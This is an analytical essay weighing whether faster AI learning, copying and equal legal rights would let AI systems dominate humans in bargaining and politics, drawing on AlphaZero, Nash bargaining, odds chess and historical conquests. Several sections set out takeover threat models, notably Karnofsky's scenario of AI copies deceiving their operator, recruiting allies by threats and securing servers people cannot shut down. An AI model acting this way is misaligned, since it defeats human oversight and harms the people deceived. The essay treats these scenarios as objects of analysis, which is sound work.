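# Whether faster software learning would give AI a decisive advantage in negotiation and power

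## What the question asks

People negotiate prices, wages, treaties and coalition agreements when nobody can impose the terms. AI systems have started to take part, both as advisers to human negotiators and as agents, which act over several steps towards a goal, for themselves or for someone they represent. Software can learn some skills in hours that take a person years, and developers can copy what one instance has learned to as many others as they have computers to run. People disagree about whether these differences would let AI systems dominate humans in bargaining and politics if both had the same formal rights.

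Part of the dispute comes from the word "faster", which can refer to at least four quantities. A system can be far ahead of people on one and behind on another.

### Four kinds of speed

Learning speed is how much skill a system gains per unit of time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, is an old example but still the clearest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the program started with only the rules of chess and played against itself, at first randomly. Training repeatedly adjusted its neural network to better predict who would win from a given position and which moves a longer search would favour. After four hours AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In Go it took eight hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, the version of an earlier DeepMind program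 that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

AlphaZero did badly on a different measure, skill gained per example. The full chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, so AlphaZero had played roughly 20 million games by the four-hour mark if the games came at an even rate. The Go run took 34 hours and 21 million games, which puts AlphaZero at about 5 million when it passed AlphaGo Lee. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues (2016) estimated that Lee Sedol had probably played around 50,000 games in his life. AlphaZero therefore played roughly a hundred times as many games as Lee to reach a standard above his. Smaller projects also need many games. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program for two and a half days on a single eight-GPU machine, using 3.25 million games.

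Hardware closed the gap between millions of games and a few hours. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's games. Nine hours on 5,000 processors is 45,000 processor-hours, or about five years of work for one of them, and each finished a chess game roughly every four seconds. As a rough identity:

learning speed = skill per example × examples per hour for each copy × number of copies

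The identity is only rough because skill per example changes as a learner improves. It still shows that AlphaZero learned fast because it played an enormous number of games, even though it gained little from each.

Language models also train on far more words than a child hears. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, reports that a child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, while developers routinely train even open-source models on trillions. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the training of one small model at about 230 billion words, against roughly 100 million that a child has met by 13. It treats the comparison as good only to an order of magnitude, since children also see, touch and talk back. Frank also fitted growth curves to the vocabulary records of 1,841 children and compared them with GPT-2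 models, an early generation of language model, which he trained on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. The children learned more from each additional stretch of language as they grew older, while the models' proportional returns stayed flat.

GPT-2 is small and dated, and a large modern model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions. Frank replies that models typically gain this ability only after training on vastly more data than any child receives. An older objection is that counting examples is unfair to the machine, because people bring years of experience (and perhaps the results of evolution) to every new task. Lake and colleagues accept that people have a much richer starting point and reply that machines need one too. Either way, skill per example counts for more in bargaining when feedback comes slowly, as it does with a ten-year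 treaty, because nobody can generate more of it. In chess, by contrast, a program can generate as many examples as its hardware allows.

Thinking speed is the number of reasoning steps a system completes per unit of time with the skill it already has. A faster system is not necessarily more skilled. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, because its network focused the search on promising lines. Software is also not always faster than people. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a typical language model performs about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token (a word or piece of a word). At 100 microseconds each, these take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second, close to human reading speed. Jang (2025), in *Ultra Instinct*, observed that voice assistants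 took half a second to a second to respond, slower than people usually reply in conversation. These figures are for particular models and hardware. Smaller models or faster hardware can beat them, and as Gwern Branwen's *llms can be faster* points out, no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought.

The remaining quantity is copying, which has no human counterpart. Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, described how thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and then share what they learned by averaging. People pass on skill through education, which he called "a slow and painful process". A firm can use one brilliant negotiating program on every contract it signs, which it couldn't do with one brilliant human negotiator. But copying spreads only the skill that exists. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero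 for each game, and a thousand copies of the chess player still couldn't play shogi. Copies also share faults, so an opponent who finds a weakness in one has found it in all.

### Authority, power and decisive advantage

Authority is a recognised right to decide, whether by signing contracts, owning property, holding office or commanding staff. Power is the ability to get what one wants, including through other people. People who have one often have the other. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he heads legitimate. But a minister has little power if her department ignores her, despite her authority, and a donor can be powerful without holding office if every minister returns the donor's calls.

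In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales also divides power into power-to, the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and power-over, the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not. When a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients gain power-to, so one party's gain need not be another's loss. Bales uses the distinction to reject the argument that humans must lose power because AI systems will gain it, since that argument starts with power-to and ends with power-over. He thinks power-to can lead to power-over, for instance when an AI system buys up scarce resources that people need or uses its wealth to control them. That step needs its own evidence, but much of the writing on AI and power barely discusses it.

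"Decisive advantage" comes from "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the threshold depends on the surroundings, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In bargaining and politics, a lower standard than Bostrom's already matters, namely a lead so large that the other side can no longer prevent or reverse the outcomes the leader chooses. An AI system would meet this standard within an industry if it could set the terms of trade for the whole industry and no court, competitor or legislature could undo them. Regularly getting somewhat better prices would not be enough.

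Comparable authority is the assumption that an AI system holds the same formal rights as the humans it deals with. It can sign binding contracts and legally own property, and its orders as a director or official carry the same weight as a person's. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, a weak AI system might obey people, one at roughly the human level of power might make deals with them, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. The assumption puts the question in the middle of this range. It also rules out the easy answer that people win because the law recognises only them.

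The question leaves open the terms on which someone grants an AI system authority, and these may matter more than the grant itself. If a company lets an AI agent sign purchase orders but can cancel the permission within the hour, the agent has real rights but a fragile position. An AI system that held office for a fixed term, or owned assets that no one could confiscate without a trial, would be more secure. It also matters whom the system serves. When an AI agent bargains for a client, the client keeps the gains, so what looks like machines dominating humans may be some people using better tools to dominate others. The other party may also be people who use AI for analysis and advice but make the decisions themselves. Against them, an AI system's advantage is limited to the skill they can't get from their own AI tools.

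### What skill can win in a single sale

Suppose a seller will accept 40 or more for a machine and a buyer will pay up to 80. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The total gain, called the surplus, is 80 minus 40, or 40. Each side's fallback, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what it gets if the talks fail. Here the seller keeps a machine worth 40 to her, and the buyer keeps his money.

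The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one price out of the range. He asked what a reasonable division should satisfy: it should leave no gain unclaimed, treat identical positions identically, ignore the units in which each side measures its gain, and stay the same if options that nobody would have chosen disappear. Only one rule meets all four conditions. It chooses the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

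(p − 40)(80 − p).

The product is zero at 40 and at 80, where one side gains nothing. Its slope, 120 − 2p, is zero at p = 60, where each side gains 20.

If the seller finds another buyer who offers 60, her fallback rises from 40 to 60. The product becomes (p − 60)(80 − p), its slope becomes 140 − 2p, and the price rises by 10 to 70. The increase comes entirely from the second buyer's offer, since he never buys anything and she is no better at negotiating than before.

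Nash's rule treats the buyer and seller as equally good bargainers. To allow for unequal skill, economists give the seller a weight a between 0 and 1 and maximise (p − 40)^a × (80 − p)^(1 − a), which gives p = 40 + 40a. Equal skill (a = 0.5) gives 60 again. A seller skilled enough to take three quarters of the surplus (a = 0.75) gets 70, the same price the ordinary seller got by finding a second buyer. A perfect negotiator (a = 1) gets 80 but no more, because above 80 the buyer does better by walking away. Patience and commitment (a binding and visible restriction of one's own later choices) can also shift the split, but only within the range from 40 to 80.

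Real bargainers seldom know each other's limits, so skill can matter more than the formula suggests. A good negotiator finds out the buyer's limit and hides her own. She may also persuade him that the machine is worth 100 to him, or invent the rival offer of 60 and get 70 because of it. Such persuasion and deception can push the price past the old limit by changing what the buyer thinks the deal is worth or what he believes about the fallbacks. A buyer who can check the claims, perhaps with his own AI adviser, is harder to sway.

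So skill at haggling can move the price only between the fallbacks. A buyer who is out-argued on every point, but knows his own interests and can still walk away, ends up no worse off than if he had never met the seller. For a decisive advantage, an AI system would need more than this skill. One way is to change the fallbacks, for example by buying up every competing supplier so that the buyer has a far worse alternative to a deal. Similarly, parties negotiating a coalition consider what a new election would bring, so a party that can improve its standing with voters before the talks gains a stronger bargaining position. The other way is to make many deals. An extra 2 is trivial on one sale but adds up to 2 million over a million sales, and copies of one skilled program can conduct all of them. The profits could then pay for better fallbacks, if customers keep coming and rivals fail to catch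 up.

### Five views

Five views disagree about how far learning speed would carry an AI system along either route.

1. Faster learning would be decisive, because a system that pulled far enough ahead would find ways to change the fallbacks themselves, by building wealth, developing technology or persuading people, as AISafety.info argues of a superintelligent AI.
2. Power rests on authority and trust, which, on Patel's account, do more than clever scheming to get large numbers of people to collaborate.
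3. Faster learning adds little to long-range strategy, since the results of a strategic choice may take years to arrive and a quick learner has to wait for them like everyone else.
4. Quick adaptation can weaken a bargainer, because the side that adjusts readily may end up making the concessions to a side that holds still.
5. Fast-growing skill makes agreements hard to keep: a party that expects to be much stronger next year has reason to reopen the terms, and its partner can see that coming.

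## The view that faster learning would be decisive

Bostrom gave the best-known version of this view in *Superintelligence*, where he named six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on these powers, lists them as intelligence amplification (the system improving itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing means reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition, and social manipulation includes winning people's support, so these two cover much of bargaining and politics.

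A system wouldn't need all six superpowers at the start. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a system able to learn has every other intellectual ability within its "indirect reach", because it can develop what it lacks. For example, a program that excelled only at AI research could use that skill to give itself better social skills. But he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could strategize at that level would have a decisive advantage almost by definition, so proponents of this view need to show that faster learning would get a system to that level.

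### Copies, numbers and time

Hinton argues that copies of a model can share what each has learned. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an excerpt from a conversation with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average what they have learned. In 2023, he argued that this sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. However, developers usually fix a model's connection strengths before releasing it, so copies share what they have seen in use only if somebody collects it and retrains the model on it.

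The number of AI copies could matter even if no copy were cleverer than a person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky (2022) notes that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

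Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar total by a different calculation in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects millions of AI instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which together would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people. He adds that the response time of the physical world may hold them back. In a negotiation, the other party's response time would too, since a ministry could take a week to answer an offer however fast the program runs.

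Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think people would have little time to adjust. In the discussion under *The problem*, MIRI's statement of the case, one participant described the pattern they have in mind, in which people usually stop being competitive at a task within a handful of years once AI systems can compete at all with professionals. Another participant replied that if AI systems about as good as people at broad skills exist for several years first, the much stronger ones will arrive in a very different world. In that case, the people bargaining with the stronger systems would have had years to get used to AI advisers of their own.

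None of these writers claims to know which plan an AI system would use to win. AISafety.info compares the situation to a game against Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated chess player. Nobody can predict which moves he will use to beat them, because anyone who could would play as well as he does, but they can still predict that he will win. The site adds that the space of possible strategies must be large enough to hide surprisingly good ones. Noughts and crosses is too simple, so a careful child can draw against any program. A sale in which both sides know each other's limits leaves little more room for such strategies, but there is plenty in a trade treaty negotiation with hundreds of clauses and several governments that could join or leave.

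AISafety.info also compares people with chimpanzees, whom humans would defeat even in equal numbers. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that power tracks intelligence so closely. He argues that much larger increases in brain size came before humans and brought no comparable gain in power, so a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. The opening post of *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* makes a related objection, that chimpanzees can't build on each other's inventions because they lack complex language, whereas people facing an AI system would have language too.

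A member of the reading group drew the opposite lesson from this history. If humans became powerful by passing on knowledge, then much better ways of passing it on should bring much more power. This reasoning supports Hinton's version of the argument more than Bostrom's, because the important difference is then copying, and no leap in raw intelligence is needed.

### Ten thousand negotiators

Together, these arguments suggest how faster learning could give software an advantage in negotiation. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a negotiating program and each copy completes 10 negotiations a day. Together they complete 100,000 a day, or 36.5 million a year. In just under two hours, they complete 8,000 negotiations, as many as a busy human negotiator who averages 200 a year completes in a 40-year career.

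Each night the company pools the records and retrains the program, so every copy starts the morning having learned from all 100,000 negotiations. The program may well learn less from each one than a person would. If it needs a hundred times as many examples, as AlphaZero roughly did, it takes eight days instead of two hours to match a career. If it needs 10,000 times as many, it takes a little over two years.

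The records also contain information about the people on the other side. AISafety.info expects AI systems to build psychological models both of people in general and of specific individuals, and pooled records would provide the data. A buyer who deals with the company twice a year may barely remember the last round, but any copy of the AI she meets could draw on every offer she has made to any other copy, how quickly she conceded, and which of her deadlines turned out to be real.

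Parallel testing may be the largest advantage. Say the company wants to know whether a new opening offer wins one more percentage point of the surplus. In the sale of the machine, where the surplus was 40, one point is worth 0.40. Deals differ a great deal, so assume that the share won has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the company tries the old and new openings n times each, the standard error of the difference between them is

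20 × √(2/n) points.

For a one-point gain to be twice the standard error, the standard error has to fall to half a point, which requires an n of 3,200. The test then takes 6,400 negotiations. At 200 deals a year, that is 32 years of work for the person, so she can't detect gains this small, however talented she is. The copies would finish in about an hour and a half, so the company could run 15 such tests a day and keep whatever works.

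Under these assumptions, the program improves daily while the person negotiates about as well as she did last year. Each assumption can be challenged, especially the last. People learn from colleagues and courses, large firms already pool the experience of thousands of sales staff, and the buyer could hire an AI adviser that has also learned from millions of deals. The program's gains must also shrink as it approaches the most the other side will pay.

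Pooled experience is also worth less than the raw count suggests. All the negotiations held on one day share that day's prices, interest rates and news. If n results have a correlation of ρ with one another, they reveal as much about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ at only 0.01, the day's 100,000 results are worth about 100. Shared conditions largely cancel out when the company compares two openings on the same day, so the quick tests still work. What the company can't learn in a boom year, however many copies it runs, is which opening works best in a recession.

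### What equal authority would change

Much of the literature on this view describes how an AI system would get around having no rights. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies need property and servers that people can't shut down. They use promises, deception or threats to recruit human allies, who rent the servers and buy the property in their own names. Or they deceive the company that runs them into thinking they are still doing its work. Each of these steps could fail, because an ally might tell someone or an auditor might notice.

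With comparable authority, an AI system wouldn't need most of this. If it had the right to own property, it could buy a data centre openly and go to court if someone tried to seize it. AISafety.info mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, who made billions anonymously by inventing Bitcoin, without doing anything that required being human. Under equal authority, an AI system wouldn't need the anonymity either. It could keep its profits from negotiation and spend them on hardware to run more copies and make more deals. Its growing wealth would also give it a better fallback in each later negotiation. People who hold this view see the lack of such rights as one of the main things that stops skill from turning into power today. They can respond similarly to the observation that powerful people are often not the cleverest, because clever people have never been able to multiply their skill by hiring 10,000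 copies of themselves.

A system with more copies can make more use of some rights but not others. The law sets no general limit on how many contracts a party may sign or how much it may own, so more copies allow greater use of these rights. Extra copies bring extra votes only if the law counts each copy as a separate person, and they do not give a minister any additional ministries.

Rights also bring liabilities. An owner can be sued, so creditors, tax authorities and competition regulators would have claims on an AI system that they don't have on a piece of software. The other side also keeps its own authority, including the right to refuse a deal. Equal authority removes an obstacle for the AI system, but it doesn't provide the assets, customers or supporters that make rights valuable.

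### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is the usual analogy for this view, and it fully supports the view when both sides start with equal material. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own chance of beating the chess engine Stockfish 14 in an even game at about 1 in 1.3 million. The blogger is an amateur with a rating of about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, where masters have about 2,200. Stockfish's estimated rating was 3,549.

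Chess players have long evened up mismatches by having the stronger side start with pieces missing. titotal used this method against the chess engine Stockfish to find out how much material would make up for the gap in skill. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two bishops missing, each side won about half the games. With a rook missing, titotal lost around 20 games before getting a draw, then played about 30 more before winning one.

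titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count of piece values, a side without its queen starts with 30 points against 39, so the other side has 30 per cent more. After both sides trade off all their bishops and knights, the count is 18 against 27, and the lead has grown to 50 per cent. Fewer pieces also leave the engine less to build tricks from. titotal concluded that some imbalance in resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome, while conceding that secret information, betrayal and new technology favour the cleverer side in real conflicts.

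Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, on the forum LessWrong, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it chooses moves as if the other side will answer perfectly. A strong human who is a queen down instead complicates the position, expecting a weaker player to make mistakes. Developers working with the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have since built versions that play this way. A commenter said the queen-odds version was trained against a model of strong human players.

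These versions do far better. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match against a grandmaster. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games with prize money as well as earlier fast ones, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight.

| Engine gives up | Opponent | Time for each human player | Result |
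|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Engine won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Engine won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Engine won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Queen for knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20 to 14 |

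Xiong was the only player to beat the engine overall in that last contest, where masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the same time limit. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25.

So titotal's figures greatly understate how well an engine can play with fewer pieces. Much of the new engines' improvement came from preparing for opponents who make human mistakes, and a negotiating program would use its pooled records to do the same. Players also found a resource advantage hard to use. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92.

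People can still beat the engine with a large enough handicap, and they need a smaller one when they have more time to think. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even in slow games at rook odds. In fast games, even players rated above 2,700 mostly lost. Kaufman measured the engine's performance at about 2,900 in the fast games and 2,300 in the slow ones. People can also learn to play better against the bots. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and credited his eventual win to practice against a related bot.

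Applying these results to bargaining requires some large assumptions. The rules of chess are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can play millions of practice games, each with a clear result. A negotiator often doesn't know what the other side wants, and may wait years to find out whether a deal was good. In chess one side's gain is the other's loss and neither can leave, while a buyer can turn down a deal and keep his fallback. Chess pieces are also a poor analogy for authority. Equal rights are more like playing by the same rules, and the assets and allies that correspond to pieces may be very unequal, in favor of either side.

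One LessWrong reader argued that chess understates the advantage of speed because the players take turns, whereas in real life a fast system could make a thousand moves for each one a person makes. This is a good argument about hacking or financial trading. But most agreements require both sides to sign, so a slow party can often insist on taking turns and on having more time for its own.

### The conquistadors

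In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests by outnumbered forces to argue that a small advantage can be enough to win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital could field and brought down the empire within a few years. Francisco Pizarro did the same to the Incas. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

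Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that an AI system could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. He attributed the conquests by Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese to better technology, strategy and diplomacy. The invaders knew when they could get away with breaking their word and how to talk local rulers into alliances. He thought they had this skill because they had practised. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast, while their opponents were meeting such an enemy for the first time. This is close to the argument from pooled experience, except that expeditions, rather than software copies, share the experience.

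Disease is the best-known objection. Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* and Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* give a central place to smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases, which killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease had no part in Afonso's success, and that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would leave the Aztecs and Incas far stronger than the invaders on paper. His critics answered that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people may no longer function as a society, so its power falls by much more than nine tenths. Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos and disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three histories. The critics are more convincing on Mexico and Peru, because the number of surviving soldiers is little guide to whether anyone can still command them, so Afonso's case is the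 stronger evidence for Kokotajlo.

Local allies made up perhaps 98 per cent of Cortés's army. The Aztecs ruled an empire of vassal states, and many of their subjects and neighbours had their own reasons to want them gone. Kokotajlo sees winning these allies as an exercise of Spanish diplomatic skill. It is just as natural to read the conquest as a regional war in which the rebels used some well-armed foreigners. The written record favours Kokotajlo's reading because much of it comes from the victors. Matt Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that the Spaniards' own letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and infantilised the people they fought. Such sources are weak evidence of how much more cunning the Spaniards were.

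There is also disagreement about how large the conquistadors' technological lead was. Kokotajlo recorded his guesses in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* before reading the histories. He expected to rank steel armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave that exact order only a 20 per cent chance. He thought the overall lead was modest. Critics think it was overwhelming, at least in the Americas, where armies had never faced cavalry. If they are right, the conquests are weak evidence of what skill can do by itself. The Incas did better in open battle once they got used to horses, but by then they had lost most of their strength. Japan, which had more time, faced Western powers with a large technological lead in the 1850s and modernised its army and economy without being conquered.

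The conquests also took place where no court had authority over both sides, so Cortés could take the Aztec emperor prisoner during talks and answer to nobody in Mexico for it. An AI system bargaining under a working legal system couldn't do that and keep its contracts. And although the invaders were few, they could call on ships, reinforcements and the reputation of a large kingdom.

Robert Clive's takeover of Bengal is closer to bargaining. Clive worked for the East India Company, a private corporation that traded in Bengal. Before the Battle of Plassey in 1757, he made a deal with Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengal ruler's army, and Mir Jafar changed sides with a large part of the troops. The Company made £2.5 million from the victory and later won the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It had turned one well-chosen bargain into control of a state, as the view predicts an AI system could.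 To do so, the Company needed a discontented general and soldiers of its own to make the deal attractive to him.

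## The view that power rests on authority and trust

On the second view, power usually comes from other people's willingness to obey, lend, vote or sign, and cleverness is only one of several ways to win them over. Clive, for example, could call on soldiers because his company had a royal charter and shareholders' money.

Patel argued for this view in May 2026. He starts from a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He points out that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, because it equates intelligence with power. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height, though he offers no data.

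He thinks games have misled people about this. Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, reward strategic reasoning because their designers removed almost everything else. In Diplomacy, an army always obeys its player, but a president can't be sure that a real army will obey.

Patel also argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Patel thinks this is because clever people benefit those around them by saving more, cooperating more and inventing things that others can use. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

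The national figures are weak evidence for this. Many estimates of national IQ come from small, unrepresentative samples, and good schools and nutrition raise scores, so prosperity may cause the high scores. Averaging would also strengthen the correlation even if nobody gained anything from clever neighbours. Suppose that ability and success correlate at 0.3 among individuals and that luck accounts for the rest. Now take groups of 1,000 people whose average abilities differ with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ability then makes the groups' average success vary by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Luck has a variance of 0.91 for one person but only 0.91/1,000 for the average of a group, so the correlation between groups is

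0.06 / √(0.06² + 0.91/1,000) ≈ 0.9.

A correlation of 0.3 among people has become 0.9 among groups without any spillovers, because individual luck averages out within a group. An AI system's luck could average out in the same way if it made many independent deals.

### What studies of ability have found

Sweden has unusually good data on how clever powerful people are, because it long required nearly all young men to take a cognitive test when they enrolled for military service. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked these scores to later careers. The average member of parliament had scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man, which on a normal curve is higher than 76 per cent of men. The figures were about 0.85 (80 per cent) for chief executives of large firms and about 1.2 (88 per cent) for doctors. Doctors scored highest, although a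 chief executive usually controls far more money and staff.

These gaps are small, but they don't mean ability is irrelevant. If the scores of members of parliament are spread as widely as everyone else's, a man's chance of holding a seat is proportional to e^(0.7x), where x is his score in standard deviations above the average. A man at x = 2 is then about four times as likely as an average man to sit in parliament, but about nine in ten members score below that level.

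Research on leadership also supports this view. In *Intelligence and Leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between the two after statistical corrections, so differences in intelligence account for about 7 per cent of the variation in leadership. In negotiation, Barry and Friedman (1998) found that people with higher cognitive ability did no better when the two sides were dividing a fixed sum, but found better deals for both sides when there were several issues to trade. This suggests that intelligence is more useful for enlarging the surplus than for capturing a larger share of it. However, when Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) pooled the research on negotiation, cognitive ability did predict some of the outcomes.

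Katja Grace of AI Impacts writes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She concludes that money, allies, social standing and visible trustworthiness often outweigh intelligence. She knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually overcome a difference in these resources.

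The usual reply is that comparing humans reveals little about a system far above the human range, because humans are all so alike in ability. Grace disputes that they are so alike. She estimates that about 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst chess players, and that anywhere from 400 to 2,800 separate amateur from random play. Programs played at amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach the world champion's level until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross part of the human range.

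She is right that the human range is wide, but chess programs have gone well beyond the top of it. Stockfish is rated about 700 points above the best human players, who would expect to score around 2 per cent against it. The Swedish curve doesn't show what would happen at a similar distance in politics. If it continued to six standard deviations above the average, a candidate there would be 67 times as likely as an average man to win a seat, but nobody can check this because almost no human has ever been that far out. The studies are good evidence that a system slightly cleverer than people would not quickly come to rule them, but much weaker evidence about a system that is far cleverer.

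Another reply is that these tests measure the wrong skills. Software may also learn charm, timing and the ability to judge whom to trust. Patel accepts this, writing that whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind. But he argues that companies currently make AI systems better at tasks such as coding, which does little for their political skill. A system trained on millions of real negotiations might be good at winning office and voters of its own, though it still wouldn't have Trump's.

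### Tools and inherited knowledge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position from the history of technology. They argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among these tools, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who are using it.

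Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that need very fast reactions or long calculations. In chess, a person working with an engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. For jobs such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tasks are rare, and they don't expect them to include political forecasting or persuading people to act against their own interests.

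This definition of power corresponds to power-to, whereas bargaining is mostly about power-over. A tool changes how two sides split the surplus if only one of them can afford it, but not if it makes both more capable. The argument therefore depends on whether assisted humans can keep up. Grace suggests that this varies with the size of the decision. Someone who can multiply large numbers in her head has an advantage when buying groceries, but not when buying a house, since anyone would use a calculator for that. By the same reasoning, a government negotiating a treaty has time to consult its AI advisers on every clause. A shopkeeper who receives forty offers a day from software can't study each one, and may have to let an AI agent answer for him.

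In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In a negotiation, these limits include the need for the other side's signature, the client's budget and the courts. The point is sound, but it applies less well to limits that depend on other people's consent. A better negotiator is better at getting signatures, so self-improvement could weaken those limits even if it did nothing about physical ones, such as a shortage of steel.

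Grace's own explanation of human success starts with Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he has inherited the discoveries made since her time, and banks and the internet let him cooperate with strangers. His share of these benefits depends on his place in society, including whether anyone employs him, pays him or listens to him.

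In Grace's view, an AI system twice as clever as any human would therefore buy a somewhat larger share of the same technology that everybody else can buy, rather than get technology twice as good. She gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance.

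But this argument depends on the size of human groups, and AI systems could be numerous too. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), agrees that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies, but replies that AI agents can also form groups and create technology. A single model running as many copies is already such a group. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is thousands of times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Grace allows for this when she says that the rewards of greater intelligence won't look like a whole society's achievements unless the AI system is as large as a society. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

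Her remaining objection is that an AI system will earn money mostly by selling its output, and that money goes to its owner. Without wages or property, the system gains little power of its own, however much it contributes to the economy. If it had comparable authority, it could keep its earnings, but it would still need people to trust it enough to hire it.

### How quickly software could earn trust

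Grace thinks AI systems are at a serious disadvantage in gaining trust, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a particular case. An AI system may pursue something slightly different from what its employer wants, and even if it doesn't, she can't verify that. If the system is only a little better than people with good tools, she may reasonably choose the people.

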